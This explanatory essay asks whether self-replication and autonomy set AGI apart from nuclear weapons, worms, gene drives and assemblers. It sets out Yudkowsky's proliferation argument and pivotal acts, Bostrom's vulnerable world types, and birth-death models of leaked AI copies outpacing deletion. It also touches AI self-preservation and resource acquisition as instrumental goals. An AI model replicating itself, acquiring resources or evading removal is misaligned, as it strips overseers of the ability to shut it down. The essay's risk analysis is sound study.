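# Self-replication and autonomy as what separates AGI from earlier dangerous technologies

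## The claim and the argument it is meant to support

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled people. People who fear it often compare it with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, and some think the comparison understates the danger. They argue that an AGI could copy itself, obtain money and computing power, and act on its own, whereas a warhead in a silo or a pathogen in a freezer does nothing until someone uses it.

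The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made this claim to large audiences. He told a London festival in September 2023 that "atom bombs could not make decisions" and that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he likened AI to a knife that chooses whether to cut salad or commit murder. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) calls Harari's way of thinking erroneous and insists that AI is a tool.

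The dispute matters beyond wording because it affects the proliferation argument made by some writers on AI risk. They argue that many groups will learn to build AGI, that a careless one will eventually cause a catastrophe, and that someone must therefore use a safe AGI to stop the unsafe projects. Critics answer that the same reasoning would have led people to condemn nuclear and biological technology, and defenders reply by pointing to the difference Harari describes.

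An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the file. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Its autonomy is the degree to which it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. A coding assistant that works unattended for a day has more autonomy than one that waits for approval before each edit. A careless builder is a developer who intends no catastrophe but releases a system without adequate safety work.

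### The proliferation argument

The best-known source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long and deliberately blunt list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Pulled out of the list and put in order, the argument runs:

1. The ability to build AGI will spread to many groups.
2. Among many builders, at least one will be careless and release a misaligned system.
3. One misaligned AGI is enough for catastrophe.
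4. Ordinary prevention, such as law, treaties and voluntary restraint, will not stop every careless builder.
5. So whoever has an aligned AGI must use it to stop the unsafe projects.

Yudkowsky argues that the ability to build dangerous AGI will spread because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He writes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker groups with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. He does not explain how he arrived at those figures.

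Analysts who are not inclined to predict catastrophe agree with him about much of this. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, and that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. They add that anyone can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, find no equivalent in AI to plutonium or enriched uranium. They say advanced chips come closest, but cite reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China.

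Still, AGI could spread either by copying a finished model or by training a new one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) is right that copying is easy once somebody releases the weights. Training a model from scratch takes an enormous number of chips, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. If the first developers of AGI keep their weights secret and secure, it won't spread until training becomes cheap. According to an article in Persuasion, training could become so cheap within a few years that nobody could monitor who was building what, and terrorist groups might eventually build AGI too. That forecast depends on how quickly costs fall, and it could reasonably be wrong by a decade.

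The more builders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be careless enough to release a misaligned system. If each of *n* builders has an independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2 per cent, that is 64 per cent for 50 builders and 98 per cent for 200. In a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general point that when many actors can each take a step unilaterally, the probability that someone takes it tends to one as their number grows. But the formula assumes independence. Builders who all rely on the same published safety method will tend to succeed or fail together, and a builder who has watched a competitor's accident is presumably less likely to repeat it. If *p* falls fast enough from one builder to the next, the overall chance can stay well short of certainty.

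The third premise matters most here, because people can learn from a competitor's accident only if they survive it. *AGI Ruin* holds that a sufficiently capable system with any reasonable channel to the outside world could make itself independent of human infrastructure. In Yudkowsky's example, the system emails DNA sequences to a company that returns proteins, then bribes or persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them, which starts a chain of increasingly capable nanomachines. Humanity would get no second attempt, hence the phrase "first critical try". But if one misaligned AGI could not wipe out humanity, a careless builder would cause an ordinary disaster, followed by an inquiry and new rules. According to Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, one question the book fails to settle is whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed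 in overthrowing humanity.

*AGI Ruin* says that if every powerful developer abstained, that would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. In 2022 that read as a condition that would never be met, but it has since become a policy proposal. The website of the later book offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and a companion page, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, argues that any state which understood the threat would want to sign. The page's example is North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not fired them at anyone. The Persuasion article also calls for a verified international prohibition. A person can therefore believe that AGI will spread by default and that one bad release would be fatal, and still reject the conclusion because they think a ban might hold.

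People who think it would not hold are left with what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a very large action taken with an aligned AGI that prevents other people from building an unaligned one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs". He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the real act would need. He also denies that a weak system could perform such an act, because a system too weak to interfere with other developers, however safe, leaves them free to carry on. Anyone attempting a pivotal act must therefore run a system that could kill everyone, and must have successfully designed it not to.

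Many people who share the worry dislike this remedy. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity should make a large change of course but objects to relying on a single person, institution or AI for the whole change. An institution's willingness to carry out a pivotal act has side effects that might outweigh the act's benefit or prevent it from happening. For example, a company known to be preparing to disable its competitors' hardware gives those competitors, and their governments, a reason to hurry.

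### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper provides the general theory behind this argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than caution.

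Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. As it turned out, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed every physics department, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating glass and batteries might have become politically possible after a few cities had been destroyed, but pieces of glass would have stayed scattered across the landscape for a long time.

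The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition", Bostrom's term for the present state of the world. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that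 the hypothesis is false, though he does not assert that it is true.

He sorts vulnerabilities by how the harm comes about:

- Type-1, "easy nukes": destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about.
- Type-2a, "safe first strike": a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it.
- Type-2b, "worse global warming": a great many actors each have a reason to do a little damage, and the damage adds up.
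- Type-0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, and ordinary, responsible people set it off by accident.

In terms of motive, the proliferation argument is closer to the accidental type of risk than to "easy nukes", where readers tend to place it because both involve a dangerous ability spreading to more people. Easy nukes destroy cities because someone wants to destroy a city, whereas the careless builder wants a working product. Bostrom describes the accidental type as the limiting case of Type-1 with no ill-intentioned actors. His historical example of such a miscalculation is the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. The designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

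A careless builder can be unlucky, under competitive pressure, or both, so Bostrom's Type-0 is an imperfect fit. He reserves Type-0 for sheer bad luck, where well-coordinated people would have gone ahead anyway. A developer who skips safety work because a competitor is six months behind has a coordination problem, which is why Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under Type-2a.

The classification matters for the fourth premise, that ordinary prevention fails. Nobody can deter a person who wants the world to end. Careless builders want to live and make money, so evidence, liability and the fear of prison can restrain them, at least if they believe the danger is real, which careless people often do not. Bostrom allows that greater caution by the pivotal actor would help against an accidental vulnerability, but only if no "onrush of incautious actors" then gets the same technology,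 or if the world has meanwhile become stable by other means. This is close to the proliferation argument. His own remedies are political, namely extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He notes that a superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would also work in theory, and a pivotal act looks like a version of that in which an AGI supplies the dominance.

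### The objection from earlier technologies, and the reply

The same argument could have been made about the atomic bomb in 1945. The physics was bound to spread, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Some government was sure to be reckless eventually, one big nuclear war would be enough to cause catastrophe, and plans for international control were going nowhere. By this reasoning, the United States should have used its monopoly to stop every other programme while it still could. Serious people came close to saying so. According to Global Governance Forum's *Bertrand Russell*, Russell argued in 1948 that if Soviet aggression continued, war would be morally worse after Moscow had the bomb than before, and some of his audience took him to be endorsing a first strike. Yet by Bostrom's count in 2019, only nine states had nuclear weapons, no non-state group was believed ever to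 have had one, and nobody had used one in war since Nagasaki. The argument also applies to laboratory biology, since the knowledge has spread widely and one careless release could start a pandemic. The critics conclude that something is wrong with an argument that would have justified preventive war in 1946 and the forcible closure of other countries' laboratories later on.

Defenders can dispute the history, because survival does not show that the odds were good. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, though Bostrom, who cites him, also cites scholars who think the risk was always very low. Defenders can also say that bombs are hard to make while software is easy to share. Klyman and Piliero draw this contrast, as do Horowitz and Kahn, but it concerns how people spread a technology, and neither pair bases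 it on machines that copy themselves or act on their own.

The self-replication reply goes further than the proliferation argument by giving a reason to believe that one release could be enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates capabilities that amplify existing risks from autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself, spreads across computing infrastructure and adapts to obstacles without human help. The paper says this could end human control permanently. Researchers also call it autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), a term that usually covers obtaining resources as well. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in a passage quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) that misaligned agents can do only so much harm while people can easily catch them and shut them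 down, and that replication gives them a way to avoid shutdown. The worry about self-copying is older than current AI. The computer scientist Bill Joy raised it in 2000 about robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines together.

"It copies itself, gathers resources and acts" packs several claims together, and they could easily have different answers.

A system self-replicates when it makes working copies of itself that can make further copies. If a person downloads a model's weights, the model has been copied but has not replicated itself. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* requires the whole process to run without human assistance, and it counts new systems of similar or greater ability as replicas, as well as exact duplicates.

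Copies of an AI system need computers to run on. The reply therefore depends on resource acquisition, which here means getting chips, electricity and money without an owner who agrees to pay for them. A system that copies files very well could still be very bad at acquiring these resources.

Strategic agency comes next. It means pursuing a goal by choosing actions based on their predicted results, including how opponents will respond. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats intelligent agency as an extremely powerful force and argues that capable agents with bad objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists self-preservation and resource acquisition among the instrumental goals, which are goals that serve almost any final goal. Evidence on this has to distinguish capability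 (what a system can do if it tries) from propensity (what it tends to do unprompted), because a test that orders a model to escape shows only capability.

Being able to spread is also different from being hard to remove. Many things spread and then die out because people clean them up, and rogue copies that administrators can delete in a week are an expensive nuisance. The argument also depends on where the autonomy comes from. If it arises in any sufficiently capable system, every careless builder of one will release an autonomous system. If designers have to add it by handing over passwords, a budget and permission to run unattended, they can also leave it out, and a law can require them to do so.

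Testing these parts against the evidence settles whether the difference is real, but not whether it repairs the argument. If AGI can replicate, fund itself and outmanoeuvre the people hunting it, that supports the premise that one misaligned system is enough, but it does not show that a treaty would fail or that training will become cheap. These abilities would also make the proposed solution riskier, because an aligned AGI able to stop every other project on Earth would need much the same ones, and its builders would have to be right about its aims the first time they used it.

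## Earlier technologies that copy themselves

People singled out self-copying as a special danger long before any AI system could do it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, intervened in Harvard's plans for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice together genes from different organisms. The biochemist Liebe Cavalieri took the council's side in an article reproduced on the web page *Dr. Liebe Frank Cavalieri (born 1919)*. He allowed that people could, at least in theory, limit the atom bomb and nerve gas, but he thought a new form of life was more threatening because nobody could control it after its release or reverse its effects. Discover's *Then your eyes shall be opened and ye shall be as gods* quotes the Caltech biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who described engineered organisms as "creations that we cannot undo". Other biologists disagreed. Time's *Doomsday*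 reports that Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School was sure the technique was safe, and half a century of genetic engineering has so far supported his view.

### Joy's amplifying factor

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, extended the worry from genes to robots and nanobots (robots on the scale of molecules). Joy argued that robots, nanobots and engineered organisms share "a dangerous amplifying factor" that bombs lack, because they can self-replicate. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. The newer technologies might need only knowledge, so a small group could cause an accident that then grew without further help.

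He made an exception for ordinary software. After 25 years of working on computer networks, he thought runaway replication there was at worst a nuisance that could disable a machine or take down a network. He feared replication that did damage in the physical world. AGI is software, so anyone who uses his argument has to explain why the exception no longer holds. Part of the explanation is that hospitals and factories now depend on networks, but the rest has to come from what an AGI could do with its copies.

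Like supporters of a ban on AGI, Joy wanted nobody to build the dangerous technology, and he did not propose anything like a pivotal act. He preferred relinquishment, meaning that people would agree to stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He also considered technological shields, such as the artificial immune system that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, but rejected them because a shield that powerful could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself.

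*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) accuses Joy of extrapolating from the technology alone and leaving out how society would respond to it. It gives earlier examples of such extrapolation. In 1940 a Caltech physicist expected uranium to power cars and family rockets. In 1974 nuclear experts forecast some 4,000 American power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100. The closest parallel is Thomas Malthus, who worried about the self-replicating human population. By his reasoning, the population should have grown 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew ninefold. The population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace.

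Brown and Duguid's argument that replication always depends on its surroundings is more useful than the failed forecasts, which show only that forecasts can be wrong. An Australasian seaweed spread from aquarium outlet pipes across the sea floor off France and California because it found a suitable niche with no predators. Unlike the native seaweeds, people can organise against such a threat, and they have limited disease with sanitary codes and computer viruses by disconnecting machines and sharing fixes. Brown and Duguid also warn that exaggerating a threat does harm, as when Malthus's arithmetic helped to justify the repressive Poor Laws.

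Brown and Duguid's argument is strong against anything that replicates blindly, but the part about robots is outdated. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills and common sense of a five-year-old. Machines now converse fluently and write software unattended. They also argued that artificial life would remain more metaphor than threat until its members could do such things as hold a debate, engineer a cartel or reach an agreement. An AGI could do all of these more or less by definition, so people would no longer be the only ones able to organise.

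### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Joy and his critics treat self-replication as a single ability, but the mathematician John von Neumann had already separated it into parts in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*. Self-replication raises a problem of self-reference. A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete blueprint of itself inside it. Because the blueprint is part of the machine, it would have to include a blueprint of the blueprint, and so on without end.

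Von Neumann's solution was to use the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy without interpreting it. His machine has four parts:

- A, a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies.
- B, a copier, which duplicates any description.
- C, a controller, which operates A and B in turn.
- I, a description of A, B and C, but not of itself.

The controller first has A build a new A + B + C by following the description. It then has B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine, and releases the result. The new machine has both the working parts and the description, so it can repeat the process. This avoids the regress because B copies the description directly, so the description does not need to describe itself.

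Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, match the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins, the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, and the description to DNA itself. The scheme also allows evolution. If the description includes an extra machine F, each offspring will build F too. A random change to the part that specifies F will alter what later generations make without stopping them from reproducing. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, distinguishes replicators that only copy themselves from those that evolve and those that also manufacture other things.

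Many things get copied without being self-replicators. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out that a constructor supplied with its own description builds another constructor, but the offspring has no description and so cannot reproduce. A copier will duplicate any description, but the description plays no active part in the copying. Likewise, a file of AI weights on a disk can be copied but does nothing to copy itself. The nearest equivalent of von Neumann's whole machine is a running model that can issue commands, copy its weights to another computer and start them there.

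A neural network can copy itself in a narrow sense. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) proves that a simple network running a 27-instruction program can output everything needed to rebuild itself exactly. But the biggest problem in practice is getting parts, and von Neumann assumed it away. His machine floats in a reservoir stocked with large numbers of every part it needs, and he thought a dozen or so kinds would be enough. Real replicators need a supply of parts, and whoever controls that supply has a way to stop them.

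### Molecular assemblers

An assembler is a hypothetical machine that would build products molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. Of all the technologies on Joy's list, it comes closest to von Neumann's design, because it would make its own working parts. Drexler described the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), along with a worst case, known as grey goo, in which artificial bacteria live on ordinary organic matter and so find raw material everywhere. In a passage that Joy quotes, Drexler warned that they could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

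Nobody has built a free-living assembler, and Drexler, who proposed the idea, came to think that nobody would have much reason to. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he summarises *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he had just written with Chris Phoenix. They argue that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. The sensible product is a desktop factory about as mobile as a printer. Runaway replication is physically possible, but somebody would have to do difficult engineering on purpose, for no commercial gain. Drexler calls grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and worries more about what people will deliberately do with the technology.

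Engineers could also make replicators that can copy themselves only while their owners let them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends a "broadcast architecture", in which the devices receive their instructions from outside, and a "vitamin architecture", in which they need an ingredient they cannot find in nature. In von Neumann's terms, the broadcast architecture removes the description from the machine, and the vitamin architecture removes part of the reservoir.

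Phoenix and Drexler's argument applies only in part to AGI. No customer wants a model that copies itself onto computers nobody has agreed to pay for, but customers do want models that install software, manage servers and solve unexpected problems without supervision. A system that does all this well has most of the skills it would need to spread. An AI company may therefore find it harder to separate its product from the dangerous ability than a nanotechnology company, which can sell its factory without developing anything close to a free-living assembler.

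### Computer worms

Worms are the only kind of self-replicating machine that people have repeatedly released. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run independently and spread fully working versions of itself to other machines. A virus adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released the first famous worm on 2 November 1988. It entered computers through a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, through a debugging option in mail software, by guessing passwords, and by using logins that one machine accepted from another without a password. It then sent a 99-line program, which the victim machine compiled and ran to fetch the rest of the worm. The worm therefore needed other people's computers to copy itself, and it could run on only two families of them. Spafford,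 in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, cites estimates that it affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines at its height, or 5 to 10 per cent of the internet.

Morris fits the description of a careless builder fairly well. He designed the worm to check whether a machine already had a copy and, if so, not to install another. But an administrator could have blocked the worm by faking the reply, so Morris made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the check would happen. Copies piled up until machines could do nothing but run them, and much of the network came to a halt, even though the worm contained no instruction to destroy anything.

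Researchers at Berkeley published interim countermeasures within 12 hours, and by the following evening there were patches for all the flaws. Brown and Duguid expect this kind of response, but Spafford notes that many sites had disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, which also delayed the fixes.

WannaCry, self-replicating software that spread on 12 May 2017, encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had leaked. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of National Health Service trusts in England, which seems too serious to call a nuisance. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

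The security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the main outbreak within hours, partly by luck. The program tried to contact an unregistered web address before it did anything else. Hutchins registered the address to track the infection and found that copies shut down when they received an answer. Unpatched machines stayed vulnerable to versions without this check, and in August 2018 a variant halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

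Both worms carried a fixed set of methods for breaking in. Once defenders had blocked those methods on a machine, the worms could not find another way in, however many copies were running elsewhere. A worm steered by an AI model might be able to find one.

### Gene drives

A gene on only one chromosome of a pair normally passes to about half of the offspring. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to more than half. The usual engineered version encodes an enzyme that cuts DNA and a guide that directs the enzyme to the matching place on the partner chromosome. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome that carries the drive as a template, which copies the drive onto the partner. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

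Suppose that this copying always works, the drive does its carriers no harm, and animals mate at random. If a share *q* of chromosomes carries the drive in one generation, the share in the next is 1 − (1 − *q*)². A drive that starts on 1 per cent of chromosomes spreads to about 92 per cent in eight generations. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would on average stay at 1 per cent.

A gene drive copies only a description and a cutting tool. The cell provides the copier and the constructor, and mating provides new cells. This reliance on a host is also the main limit on the drive. Drives cannot spread this way through bacteria or viruses, which do not reproduce sexually, and they would take centuries to spread through a species with long generations. Mutations at the cutting site can also make a chromosome immune, and natural selection favours immune chromosomes if the drive is harmful.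 A mosquito drive from Imperial College London spread through caged populations at first, then declined as resistance built up. In 2018 researchers there aimed another drive at a sequence that tolerates hardly any change, and caged populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations, which left the drive without hosts to spread through.

Unusually, much of the caution about gene drives came before any accident. Kevin Esvelt, one of the biologists who proposed building them with modern gene-editing tools, later argued against field trials of versions that could spread indefinitely. He and his colleagues designed "daisy" drives, a chain of genetic elements in which each drives only the next. Nothing drives the first element, so it gradually disappears from the population and the others follow. As of 2025, nobody was known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild.

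Gene drives nearly meet the first two premises of the proliferation argument, since many laboratories could build one and a careless release might spread across a species' whole range. They do not meet the third, because losing one species of mosquito would not end civilization.

### The technologies compared

Computer worms and gene drives already copy themselves and find inputs in their environment. People contained the worms because a worm cannot change its methods when someone blocks them. Mutation changes a gene drive only at random, usually for the worse. The case for treating AGI as a new kind of danger therefore rests on the combination of copying with the properties in the last two columns of the table below.

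Here, "adapts" means that the system or its descendants can get around a new obstacle without a designer's help. "Chooses targets" means selecting them by predicting results, which is strategic agency; following a fixed rule does not count. An engineered pathogen would fall between the gene drive and AGI, since it can evolve quickly but does not plan. The assembler listed is the free-living kind, which nobody has built. The entries for AGI are based on what the definition implies or what its defenders assert, and experiments may or may not support them.

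| Technology | Copies itself | Finds its own inputs | Adapts | Chooses targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | No | No | No | No, people aim it |
| Chemical weapon | No | No | No | No, people release it |
| Conventional worm | Yes | Yes, among computers with particular flaws | No, someone must rewrite it | No, it follows a fixed search rule |
| Gene drive | Yes, using the cell's machinery | Yes, through mating within a species | Barely, by random mutation | No, it cuts one DNA sequence |
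| Free-living assembler | Yes | Yes, from organic matter | Only if copying errors are heritable | No |
| AGI | Yes, if it can reach its weights and suitable hardware | Disputed, since it needs computers that others make and own | Yes, by changing its plans | Yes, if it pursues goals of its own |

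## How copying changes the size of an accident

Ten bombs do about ten times the damage of one, or less if their targets overlap. With a replicator, the number released matters much less, because the harm depends on whether the copies multiply faster than people remove them and, if they do, on what eventually stops their growth.

A nuclear explosion contains a runaway copying process, since each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. But the fuel blows itself apart in about a millionth of a second, and the explosion does not make another bomb. The amount of fuel in the casing limits the reaction, whereas a computer worm is limited only by the number of vulnerable machines in the world, which its author does not control and may not know.

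### The birth-death model

Biologists and epidemiologists often describe self-replicating populations with a birth-death model. In the model of a leaked AI system, each copy makes new copies at an average rate *b* per day, and people remove each copy at an average rate *d* per day. Removal means anything that stops a copy for good, such as an administrator deleting it. The removal rate applies to each copy separately because, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns, a spreading population would have "no single off switch".

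A copy that makes *b* new copies a day and lasts 1/*d* days on average makes *b*/*d* new copies in its lifetime, a ratio called the replication number, *R*. Allen's *Continuous-Time Birth and Death Processes* gives the expected population after *t* days as *N*e^((*b* − *d*)*t*), where *N* is the starting number of copies. The population grows exponentially if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if *R* is below 1.

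The expected population is an average, and a single release may do much better or worse, because someone might delete the first copy before it makes a second. To find the probability *q* that one release dies out, consider what happens first. With probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), someone removes the original copy and the line ends. With probability *b*/(*b* + *d*), it makes a second copy, and then both lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². So:

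*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*, which is 1/*R*. If *R* is at most 1, the release is certain to die out. If *R* is above 1, it dies out with probability 1/*R*. With *n* independent releases, the chance that at least one persists is 1 − (1/*R*)^*n*. Epidemiologists use the same formula for diseases, and have used it to estimate the chance that Ebola would keep spreading if it reached Nigeria (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020, *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*).

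Below the threshold, the size of an accident is still roughly proportional to the number of releases, as it is with bombs. One release leads on average to *R* copies in the next generation, *R*² in the one after that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *R*) copies including the first. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, estimate that *R* was 0.30 for monkeypox among people in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s. Each infection from an animal therefore led to an average of about 1.4 human cases, and twice as many such infections would have meant about twice as many cases. Above the threshold this proportionality disappears, because the copies from one release may die out or may fill every niche they can reach.

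### A worked example

Suppose an AI system leaks and the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody removes any. Three days is an assumption to keep the arithmetic easy, not a measured copying speed. It gives *b* = ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23 per day. One copy becomes a million after about 20 doublings, or about 60 days.

Defenders can stop the growth if they find and remove copies within an average of 1/0.23 days, or about 4.3 days. The table shows what happens when they are faster or slower.

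| Average time to removal | *R* | Expected doubling time | One release dies out | At least one of ten independent releases persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.69 | None, it shrinks | 100% | 0% |
| 4.3 days | 1 | None, it stays level | 100% | 0% |
| 5.4 days | 1.25 | 15 days | 80% | 89% |
| 8.7 days | 2 | 6 days | 50% | 99.9% |

Near the threshold, small differences in removal time matter a great deal. If defenders take 5.4 days to remove each copy instead of 4.3, the chance that at least one of ten releases persists rises from zero to 89 per cent. Removal that fails to stop the growth still slows it. At *R* = 1.25, a population that survives its first weeks typically takes almost nine months to reach a million copies, compared with two months if nobody removes any.

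A few harmless leaks are also weak evidence of safety. At *R* = 1.25, five separate leaks would all die out about a third of the time. A developer who had seen this happen might reasonably expect a sixth leak to die out too, not realizing that the system was above the threshold.

### The ceiling on growth

No population doubles forever. The usual way to add a limit is the logistic equation, in which *N* is the current population and *K* is the ceiling:

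d*N*/d*t* = (*b* − *d*) × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

The number of copies, *N*, grows almost exponentially while it is small, slows as it approaches a ceiling, *K*, and then stops growing. For software, the ceiling depends on how many computers can run it. If copying fails whenever the target machine already has a copy, the population levels off at a share 1 − 1/*R* of the usable machines, where *R* is the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, measured while copies are still rare. With a million usable machines, that is 200,000 copies at *R* = 1.25 and 500,000 at *R* = 2. Removing copies faster reduces *R*, which lowers the ceiling and slows growth.

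The Slammer worm of January 2003, which spread through a flaw in Microsoft database software, is a good example of a replicator that reached its limit. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one copy would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer article by the same team, reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines in all and took about ten minutes to reach 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones. Growth slowed because the copies competed for bandwidth and kept trying machines that were already infected or immune. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the network, but by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

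A faster replicator does not necessarily make more copies. The Code Red worm of 2001 spread more slowly than Slammer, taking 37 minutes to double, yet it infected more than 359,000 machines, probably more than Slammer did.

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and could run on any machine with the flaw it exploited, whereas a capable AI model needs expensive hardware. A comment on *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario about escaped AI systems, suggests that a rogue population of models with roughly human ability could not exceed a few million copies because the models would be too large. That limit would rise if models became smaller, chips became cheaper, or the copies could earn money to rent more machines.

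In theory, chance fluctuations eventually kill off any population with a maximum size, but this is little comfort because it can take centuries. In Allen's example, with time measured in days, a population capped at 5 lasts less than a year on average, while one capped at 10 lasts more than 300 years.

### Where the model fails for AI

The birth-death model treats copies as if they ignored one another. That is about right for Slammer, but AI agents can divide up work and share what they find. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population whose members try to break into computers and start more agents there. If they work separately, the population grows only if each agent's chance of success is high enough to make up for losses, and its size makes no difference. If they work together, a larger group succeeds more often, so there can be a critical size below which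 the population declines and above which it grows:

*N*_crit = *N*_ref × ((1 − *p*_ref)/(1 − *p*_crit))^(1/*β*)

Here *p*_ref is the chance of success for a group of the tested size, *N*_ref, and *p*_crit is the chance at which additions balance losses. The exponent *β* measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs 20 per cent to break even. With *β* at 0.035, each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent, but any group larger than about 463 still grows.

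In the basic model, if *R* is below 1 for a few copies, it is below 1 for any number. But if copies cooperate, a safety test in which 16 die out doesn't show that 1,000 leaked copies would die out too. Companies already run agents in such numbers. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI used about 10,000 at once on a single mathematics problem.

The threshold of 463 is only an illustration, and it is very sensitive to *β*. Crawley and Tanaka estimate *β* from OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, which is only part of what an agent would need to do to spread. Their estimates range from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the threshold is about 1,780 copies at the lowest estimate and about 90 at the highest. They also assume that usable machines never run short and that defenders remove the same share of copies however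 many there are, though a large population may well be easier to notice. If coordination becomes harder as the group grows, the population may also stop growing above some size, or not grow at any size.

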